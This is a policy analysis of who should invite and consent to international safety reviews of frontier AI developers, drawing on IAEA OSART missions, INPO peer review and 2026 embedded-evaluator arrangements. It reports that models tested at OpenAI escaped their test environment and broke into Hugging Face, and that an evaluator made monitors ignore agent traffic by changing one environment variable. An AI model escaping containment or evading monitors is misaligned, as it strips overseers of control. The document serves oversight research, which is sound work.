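# Who invites and who must consent to international safety reviews of private frontier AI developers

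## How nuclear safety missions are requested, and how AI developers differ

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. In a safety review, outsiders examine the company's models, practices or premises to find weaknesses in safety. The review is international if the team, or the body behind it, comes at least partly from outside the developer's home country. Governments and companies have not settled who should request international reviews of frontier developers, or who would have to consent to them.

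Nuclear power has had a working system of international safety reviews for decades. In 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, set up its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme. In an OSART mission, a team of foreign specialists spends up to three weeks at a nuclear plant and compares what it sees with the IAEA's safety standards. By 2022, the agency had run more than 200 of these missions, all on request.

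The phrase "on request" covers several different acts. The sponsor of a review is the body that calls for it, picks the team and receives the report. The invitation is the formal request that starts the review. Consent is the agreement of anyone who could lawfully stop the review, whether or not they asked for it. Leverage is whatever a sponsor can grant or withhold to make a company accept a review and act on it. In an OSART mission, the state and the IAEA share the sponsor's role. The state calls for the review and receives the report, and the IAEA picks the team.

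### From the letter to the follow-up visit

An IAEA Member State requests a mission by sending a letter that names the plant. Under the procedure in the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, the state sends the letter to the head of the agency's safety department 18 to 24 months before the proposed visit. The utility, the plant or the national regulator must also formally commit to pay, although an IAEA fund can cover the cost in eligible countries.

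The agency then appoints a team leader from its own staff, who arranges a preparatory meeting at the plant, 12 to 18 months before the mission according to an IAEA leaflet. At this meeting, the team leader and the plant's managers agree on the scope. A review of an operating plant normally covers ten areas, including leadership, training, maintenance, radiation protection and accident management, but the plant's managers can ask for a different selection. The review does not cover security, though reviewers who come across a security problem may raise it with the plant manager.

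Next the plant assesses itself against the IAEA standards and, at least a month before the visit, sends the team a package of documents on its organisation, practices and performance. It names a contact for every review area and a senior employee as "host plant peer". The peer sits in on the team's own meetings, so the plant learns of the reviewers' concerns as they arise.

The team has a leader and a deputy from the IAEA, up to 16 outside experts, and up to three observers from plants that plan to host a mission. Each reviewer needs at least ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory post. No team member may be a national of the host country. According to the IAEA's 2022 brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, reviewers generally spend more than half of their time in the field watching people work, and the team leader briefs the plant manager every day.

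The team classes its findings as recommendations, suggestions or good practices, and ties each recommendation or suggestion to a specific requirement in the IAEA standards. At the exit meeting on the last day, the reviewers present their findings by area, and the team leader gives the plant manager the team's technical notes, which remain restricted. The leader then writes the official report. The utility and the regulator may comment on the draft before the IAEA sends the final text through official channels to the state that requested the mission. For 90 days, only the IAEA, the utility and the regulator have the report. The restriction then ends unless the host country asks to keep it.

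Twelve to eighteen months later, a smaller group from the original team returns for about a week and grades the plant's response to each finding as resolved, satisfactory progress or insufficient progress. In 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, the IAEA counted more than 97% of findings in the two better grades. That is a good record for a procedure without penalties, but it is little guide to how a reluctant operator would behave, because every plant counted had agreed to both the mission and the follow-up visit.

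### Two separate agreements

The state's request and the company's agreement are easiest to tell apart where the plant is private. In June 2011 a team visited Seabrook, a New Hampshire reactor operated by a subsidiary of NextEra Energy Resources. According to its report, the IAEA made the visit "at the request of the government of the United States of America". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, signed the contract for the visit, *IAEA Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2011), with the IAEA. NextEra did not sign it. The NRC agreed to pay up to $81,370 for travel and lodging, and either party could withdraw on 15 days' notice. The NRC described the mission as "outside the normal NRC regulatory process" and, in a press release, *International Safety Review Team Visits Seabrook Nuclear Plant* (2011), called it a voluntary peer review.

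So the company's consent has to be inferred from the documents it supplied, the staff it made available and the closing line of the IAEA's summary, which says that Seabrook's managers "indicated a willingness to accept a follow up visit". This wording implies that the managers were not acting under an order.

The consent was more than a formality. The team, which included an expert from China, found deteriorating equipment, slow work on long-standing problems and staff who left some minor anomalies unreported. Seabrook's licence renewal application was pending at the time. The report went to NextEra and the US government, and NRC staff read both the draft and the final version. They agreed with the findings, saw nothing that needed further regulatory review, and placed the final report in the NRC's public document system.

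Three years later, Clinton Power Station, an Exelon plant in Illinois, went through the same process. The IAEA recorded a request from the US government and the management's willingness to have the team return. The NRC's press release, *International Safety Review Team Visits Clinton Nuclear Plant* (2014), again described the review as voluntary. In 2017 a team visited the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which the NRC covered in *International Safety Review Team Visits Sequoyah Nuclear Power Plant*. Sequoyah belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, so its owner had much closer ties to the government requesting the review.

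Regulators may also be able to encourage companies to accept international reviews by counting them towards routine inspections. The title of a 2018 NRC record, *NRR Approval For Sequoyah Osart Baseline Inspection Credit*, suggests that the NRC did this for the mission at Sequoyah. If so, a company that let foreign reviewers in could expect somewhat fewer visits from domestic ones.

A government and an operator may disagree about whether to have a mission. An operator that wants an ordinary mission still needs its government to write the letter. If the government wants one and the operator objects, the government might be able to force entry through its regulator, but the visit would then be an inspection with foreign staff and would lose much of what makes an OSART mission useful.

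### Reviewing a company instead of a plant

An ordinary mission covers one site. Since 2013 the IAEA has also offered the Corporate OSART, which examines the central functions of a company that runs nuclear plants. Under the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), the company's headquarters hosts the mission, and the review can cover areas such as corporate management, independent oversight, staffing, communications and procurement. Most reviewers are current or recently retired senior managers with corporate-level experience. In a typical two-week schedule, they start at headquarters, spend a few days visiting plants and engineering centres, and then return to compare what they heard at headquarters with what they saw on site.

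The agency sets the scope by going through the full list of activities that support safe operation and asking whether headquarters carries out each one, directly or through a contractor. If it does, the activity falls within the review, and any contractor involved may take part. If neither headquarters nor any plant carries out the activity, the team lists it as a gap and raises it with the company. The method would work for an AI developer with little change, because executives at headquarters decide which model to train, which tests it must pass and who may halt a release, and the developer may rent much of its computing from another firm.

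The guidelines describe the invitation under a heading about Member State requests, but the text says the operating organisation makes the request "via its corporate level", its regulator or another government body. The initiative can therefore come from the company, and on a plain reading its own headquarters may even send the letter. The state still has a formal role, because the IAEA delivers the final report to the Member State as the party that requested the mission. If too many findings show insufficient progress at the follow-up, the agency can only recommend that the state invite it back a year later.

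### Why consent is enough

The IAEA says neither kind of mission is a regulatory inspection or an audit against national rules. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* adds that the teams do not try to judge a plant's overall safety performance. A mission therefore ends without a pass or a fail, and the team cannot fine an operator or shut a reactor. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to Sizewell B*, on a British plant visited in 2015, offers its recommendations "for consideration by the responsible United Kingdom authorities". An operator that agrees to a mission risks only extra work and some embarrassment.

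The method also needs a willing host. Reviewers learn much from open conversation with plant staff. In a Corporate OSART, the company may present a weakness it has found and a plan to fix it, and the team will record the weakness as a self-identified issue if it finds the plan reasonable. An unwilling company would have little reason to volunteer anything, and it could narrow the review's scope at the preparatory meeting.

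A further reason, which matters more for the comparison with AI, is that nuclear plants already have compulsory oversight, so the voluntary mission does not have to supply it. In *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the NRC assigns primary responsibility for a plant's safety to the licence holder and describes its own programme of inspection and enforcement. If NextEra had turned the IAEA away, Seabrook would still have had NRC inspectors. Anyone who cites OSART missions as proof that voluntary review can keep an industry safe has to account for this compulsory oversight.

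The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service reviews national regulators rather than plants, and no higher inspectorate examines a regulator if a mission doesn't take place. In 2022 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to consider hosting a mission in the near term, to carry out a self-assessment first and to report back by August 2024. The commissioners would then decide on the next step. In March 2023, when other countries reviewed the United States under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the scope and timing of a mission were still listed among the country's challenges. The NRC had not refused a mission, but it controlled the timing, as a frontier developer would if it alone decided when reviewers could come.

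### What is different about frontier AI developers

Private ownership matters little, though it is the most obvious contrast with an agency built around states. Seabrook and Clinton were privately owned, and their owners let foreign reviewers in. The lack of a single site is not a serious obstacle either, because the Corporate OSART already reviews a headquarters and treats its sites as places to check.

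In the United States, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, a company needs no operating licence to train or release a frontier model. A reactor operator that declines a voluntary mission still answers to a regulator that can order changes or shut down the plant. An AI developer that declines may face no other outside examination, so its consent matters far more than NextEra's did. The sponsor also has less to bargain with, because there are no routine inspections to offer credit against.

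A frontier developer's home government may also differ from the host state. The home government is that of the country where the developer has its headquarters and main legal seat. The host state is the one where the reviewed plant, office or data centre stands. At Seabrook the United States was both, and one letter covered everything. A frontier developer may have its legal seat in California, a research office in London and rented computing in a third country. A request from one of those governments would not obviously count as a request from the others, and each may have its own legal grounds for keeping a team out.

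Unlike reactors, AI models can also be copied. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a company can run the same file in many data centres at once or publish it for anyone to download. Both industries can endanger people abroad, since nuclear fallout crosses borders, but with AI the full hazard can exist in a country that has no site to inspect and no developer to ask. That strengthens the case for giving such countries some say in who calls for a review.

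The speed of AI development mostly affects the timetable of a review. Clinton's original licence ran for 40 years, so a team that came back after 18 months found the same reactor. Leading AI developers replace their main models far more often, and a team that arrived 18 to 24 months after the letter would probably find a different model from the one that prompted the request. Any sponsor would therefore need a shorter procedure or a standing invitation.

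Commercial secrecy affects who can sit on the team, and therefore who can sponsor it. A Slovak plant manager who studies Seabrook's maintenance records does not compete with NextEra for customers in New England. Frontier AI developers sell similar services to the same customers worldwide, and their training methods are a large part of what sets them apart. The people best able to judge those methods often work for a rival. The IAEA's nationality rule would worsen the shortage of reviewers, because dozens of countries can supply experienced reactor staff but frontier AI expertise is concentrated in a few, above all the United States and China. Excluding Americans from a review of an American developer would rule out much of the available talent, and much of the rest would work in China. An American AI company or its government might well refuse a Chinese expert, whom Seabrook could admit without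 much difficulty.

The usual OSART scope would not fully suit AI developers either. The missions exclude reactor design and security. At an AI developer, a review with those exclusions would omit the model itself and the protection of its weights against theft, two of the main things an outsider would want to examine. If the review included them, the company would have to consent to much more than a nuclear operator does. A sponsor would also have to find criteria for the review, because AI has no international safety standards with the standing of the IAEA's.

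Five kinds of body could act as sponsor. A developer could invite reviewers itself, choosing the team and receiving the report. An industry body could make review a condition of membership, much as nuclear operators review one another through their own associations. The home government could request a review, as the US government did for Seabrook, or write a duty to accept reviewers into law. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could lead a review with its foreign counterparts. A treaty secretariat, the permanent staff of a treaty-based organisation such as the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), could send teams under rules that member states had accepted in advance.

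## The case for developers inviting reviewers themselves

The developer is the simplest of the five possible sponsors because it can issue the invitation and consent to it on the same day, without waiting for a statute, a treaty or an agreement with its competitors. It also holds most of what a reviewer needs, including knowledge of which internal systems matter and which engineers understand them. A government can order a company to open its offices, but the order does not give inspectors that knowledge, and staff who resent the visit have many ways to withhold help.

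METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, tried out an invited review of this depth in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attacking the systems that monitor the AI agents Anthropic uses in its own work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it, by changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. Someone testing the finished model over the internet would have had little chance of finding either flaw. An inspector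 with legal powers might have found them eventually, though probably not in three weeks.

Reviews can also start sooner when developers invite the reviewers themselves. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would take in outside evaluators, and a team had access by mid-October, whereas an OSART mission takes well over a year to arrange.

Developers also have a security reason to prefer this arrangement. To let outsiders examine a sensitive system remotely, a company has to issue credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. Evaluators who work in the company's offices on its laptops create less of that risk, so the company can show them more.

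### The commitments of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed partly by an incident in July, when models being tested inside OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, because without them nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Coordination among companies in democratic countries would come next, followed by coordination among governments worldwide.

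An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei wanted such evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models pursue the aims their makers intend, both during and after training. He committed Anthropic to the plan unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other developers. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of his terms, the evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

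Other chief executives responded within days. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the companies' calls for embedding. Amodei's promise of an ongoing arrangement carries more weight than general support, which does not amount to inviting reviewers.

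Anthropic has also moved furthest in practice. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the consultancy Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators, and Anthropic had begun early discussions with Hugging Face and several others.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), gives the terms in more detail. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, workspace and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It argues that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with its rivals, that a leak of the architecture would do a lot of harm, and that the architecture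 seldom matters to a risk assessment. The six work apart from the rest of METR, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic grants this much to METR alone. It sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what to show for a narrow question and must approve anything the evaluator publishes.
- In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions in agreed categories, and the evaluators may say publicly whether they think the cuts were justified.
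- The top tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

SecureBio's trial review, published in July, shows how much a company can disclose on tighter terms. Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, but kept the right to veto or redact the review.

OpenAI has so far admitted evaluators for limited periods. METR and Redwood Research, another American AI safety group, spent six days on site in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had planned for two days and agreed to more when questions remained. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. On 22 October METR published the results of a longer exercise, in which one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking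 OpenAI's internal monitoring. Before any of the September statements, Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Terms for a credible invitation

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the Evaluator Forum's letter, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, on at least five conditions.

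The signatories ask that evaluators be independent of developers. Developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Developers should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be free to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators also need protection against retaliation, whether through lawsuits or the loss of funding after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and should include private conversations with staff.

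Anthropic's October terms come close to this on access but are weaker on redaction, because Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. Its redaction rights were broader still for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, where it could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, but they had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

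The letter leaves many practical matters open, including how long evaluators should stay. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, group these into seven questions for a developer and its evaluators to settle beforehand.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
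| How should they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When should reviews happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuous review, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
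| What terms should apply? | Access rights, information handling, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work begins |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later also government, where internal routes fail |

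Timing is the issue most relevant to who invites reviewers. A developer that decides when each review happens can ask for one when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues warn of this selection effect, which is a strong argument for a standing team, because the developer then decides once to invite reviewers and cannot easily choose when they conduct each review. Unannounced visits would also solve the problem, but they are costly to arrange, and companies may be reluctant to accept them voluntarily.

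The paper also discusses an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the report that outsiders most needed. The paper instead favours a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels for judging how much confidence a review deserves. Level one covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, and level four requires continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. METR's three-week exercises look closer to level one. The standing team at Anthropic has the continuity of the higher levels. But level four cannot depend on the company's good faith, and it is hard to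 see how an invited review could reach it while the developer issues the laptops, controls the permissions and makes the final decision on redactions.

### Choosing, paying and dismissing the evaluators

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weak here because a bank can neither choose its examiners nor send them away. One reply is that few organisations can do this work, so a developer cannot easily shop around for a friendly one. Embedding several evaluators at once, as the Evaluator Forum recommends, would make that harder still. A better remedy would be for the developer to invite the review and let somebody else pick the team,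 as the IAEA picks the team for an OSART mission. The developer would lose little if it could still object to reviewers with a real conflict of interest.

The objection that a developer can withdraw its invitation is harder to answer. METR's team works under an enforceable contract, and a company that expelled a team it had publicly announced would have to explain itself to customers, employees and legislators. This deters withdrawal in ordinary times, but the deterrent is probably weakest when evaluators have found something serious and a competitor is about to release a better model. Charnock and colleagues add that voluntary assessments expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks that developers who stay out avoid, which gives even a willing company some reason to reconsider.

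In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does not rely on goodwill alone and includes embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in American legislation. Under a White House accord, companies have already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On this view, developers invite evaluators in order to get started before a law exists. Once a law required the evaluators' presence, a developer could no longer dismiss them at will, but it would also no longer really be their sponsor.

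Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail a similar test.

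Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer would be impractical, because too few people have the expertise. They prefer disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff, and imposing a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. American law already requires certain senior bank examiners to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluators' colleagues who are not embedded could also check their findings. Rotation would be difficult for a team of six, since each newcomer would have to learn Anthropic's systems from the beginning.

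METR's record so far offers some reassurance. In a review published on 20 October, it attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards. METR reached this unflattering conclusion under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, 春夏冬 reports, but Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything. METR can therefore criticise its host, although friendship might also affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and readers could not tell from a published report.

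Funding raises a different problem for each evaluator. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Anthropic is discussing a trial with METR and other non-profits in which the non-profits would pay for some embedded work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

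Anthropic's definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the company being evaluated. Accenture is large enough that fees from one client need not make it dependent. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work used Anthropic's models, Accenture would have trouble meeting the Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business.

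The complaint about staffing seems right for now. METR has six people for a whole company whose systems change constantly, far fewer than the IAEA can send to a single power plant. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with top-tier access, each publishing its own analysis.

More staff would not settle what they should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

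A review team would face this difficulty whoever sponsored it. The difficulty somewhat supports starting with invitations, since evaluators need to work inside companies to develop better methods. But Cotra's argument also strengthens the case against heavy redaction, because other researchers cannot build standards on judgements whose evidence they have not seen.

### Making an invited review international

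Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and so are METR, Redwood Research and SecureBio. The deepest reviews of frontier developers so far have therefore been largely domestic, even though the models are sold worldwide.

Accenture may come closest to changing that. It is legally based in Ireland, and Faculty, the subsidiary that will lead the work at Anthropic, began as a London company. If Faculty sends British staff, the review will be modestly international. It will also be the review that Anthropic pays for, so its most foreign evaluator would have the weakest claim to financial independence.

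The reporting lines are also domestic. Evaluators report to the developer and then, after redactions, to the public, so a foreign government learns only what the public learns. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to "an appropriate government body", but they don't specify which country's. Most people would assume an American one for a company headquartered in California.

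The Evaluator Forum's conditions do not mention nationality, but the call for differing viewpoints could easily cover it. Qualified people exist outside the United States, and the letter's signatories include academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Uppsala. Within the limits of its home government's laws, a developer could invite a foreign organisation into its top tier of access and let it give an unredacted report to a safety institute abroad.

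Developers have only a moderate incentive to invite international reviewers themselves. Each additional evaluator is another possible source of leaks, and officials at home may dislike foreigners having company laptops. But a European hospital or ministry may give more weight to a report from an evaluator it already knows than to one from METR, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want such customers.

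## The case for an industry body

An industry body can make reviews a condition of membership. A company consents once, when it joins, and the body then decides when reviewers come and who they are. This would fix the main weakness of relying on a developer's own invitation, which is that the developer can time it to suit itself or withdraw it. Nuclear operators set up such a system in the United States after Three Mile Island, and a worldwide one after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

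### How nuclear operators review one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, its president, Zack Pate, traced the idea to the Kemeny Commission, which had investigated Three Mile Island for President Carter. The commission found that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards.

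Membership in INPO is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO evaluates each plant every two years. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a two-week visit by a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants. The system covered 104 reactors at 66 sites when a US commission studied it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Unlike an OSART mission, an INPO visit does not require a letter from a government, and a plant cannot put it off until a year when it expects to do well.

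Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh once worked at INPO, so he is hardly neutral, but a former NRC official gave Camacho much the same account.

The worldwide body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, according to INPO's *Our History*. INPO runs the Atlanta centre. At an NRC conference (*Special Plenary*, 2026), Nieh recalled travelling to China while working for that centre to see how the country's nuclear programmes were performing. His trip is probably the closest precedent for an international review of AI developers that starts without a government's request. The precedent is imperfect because China's nuclear operators are state-owned and the government could presumably have kept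 him out.

### What gives INPO its force

INPO cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor, so it relies partly on embarrassment. Jim von Suskil, a vice president of NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives had to answer to their peers for their results and decisions. Another industry figure said that if INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately."

Insurance puts stronger pressure on operators to join. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of onsite property insurance at each reactor site, and names a single provider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. In 1984 that insurer required Philadelphia Electric, a utility, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors as a condition of cover. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a commentator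 on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. If that is right, membership is voluntary only in name, because the law requires insurance and the insurer expects INPO's inspections.

Operators also have a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, they share the cost of a serious accident at any American plant. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made utilities notice this, which led them to create INPO.

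Membership also appears to benefit operators financially. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement is due to INPO.

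The reports are private. INPO's *Member Services* offers members "confidential assessments", and the reviewers present their findings to the utility's senior executives. The insurer may see a report under the terms of its policy, but the plant's neighbours and foreign governments ordinarily cannot. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to be frank, but it also means the public cannot tell whether a utility has acted on the findings.

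### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, shows both INPO's strengths and its limits. The details are public because Austin, one of the company's top executives, sent the NRC a long confidential letter in which Pate set out what INPO had found (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators saw clear signs of declining performance at Peach Bottom and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, accountability and the plant's "culture". They came back a year later, sooner than the normal schedule required, and put the plant in the lowest of INPO's five categories. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the meeting on the results that he wrote again about it. A small team checked on progress in April 1986, and Pate met the two top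 executives privately that month after operators mishandled a control rod. In October the plant moved up one category.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its control-room crews more professional had reported the problem to managers, without success, and then to the NRC. INPO had been right about the weak supervision for more than two years, but its severity became clear only when the engineers went to the regulator.

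After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of five advisers from the industry. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the advisers. In August Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but any improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not changed. The chief operating officer disagreed and said the trouble was confined to the plant. An INPO evaluation in September put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category.

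INPO also had to argue for access to evidence. In December the company refused to let it read the files of an internal investigation into the sleeping. Pate phoned to insist that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and after a long conversation the chief operating officer agreed. The files contained allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands there. INPO concluded that the company had understated the problem.

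Pate wrote to the chairman of the board committee on 11 January 1988, blaming headquarters for the failures and warning that moving the same managers into new posts would not solve them. Pate asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior managers, and enclosed copies for every director. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues", although he said management accepted full responsibility.

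New managers then took over. An NRC transcript records them telling the commissioners that the culture at headquarters had to change as well as the plant. Later in 1988 the NRC fined the company, the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

INPO was willing to tell a paying member's directors that their executives had failed, and its diagnosis held up better than the company's. A developer that picks its own reviewers might never get such blunt criticism. But more than two years of private warnings had achieved little while the reactors were running. The January letter arrived when both reactors were shut down and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The NRC had already rejected the company's explanation the previous September, so the change of management can't be credited to INPO's letter alone.

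### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a trade body for safety. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Dupré reported its founding with some scepticism in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders gave it four tasks: supporting safety research, identifying good practices, sharing knowledge with governments and academics, and encouraging socially useful applications of AI.

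In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. INPO similarly collects reports of equipment failures and operator errors from one plant and circulates them to the others. A developer that learns how attackers got around a competitor's safeguards can fix its own before they try again.

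The Forum's founding mandate did not give it power to send inspectors into a member company, rate the company's safety or expel it for poor performance. Members decide what to share, so a company that doesn't know about a weakness, or would prefer not to mention it, can remain in good standing. The Forum could still give a review body a contact list and a common vocabulary.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

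Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a more ambitious body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry. Under FINRA and its predecessors, industry participants wrote rules, inspected firms, investigated violations and disciplined or expelled members (Cato Institute, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business.

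Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised equivalent for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version, a US-led body with federal oversight. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), he wanted a board of independent technical experts to review models, with the industry paying for the staff and computing. The board would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the idea.

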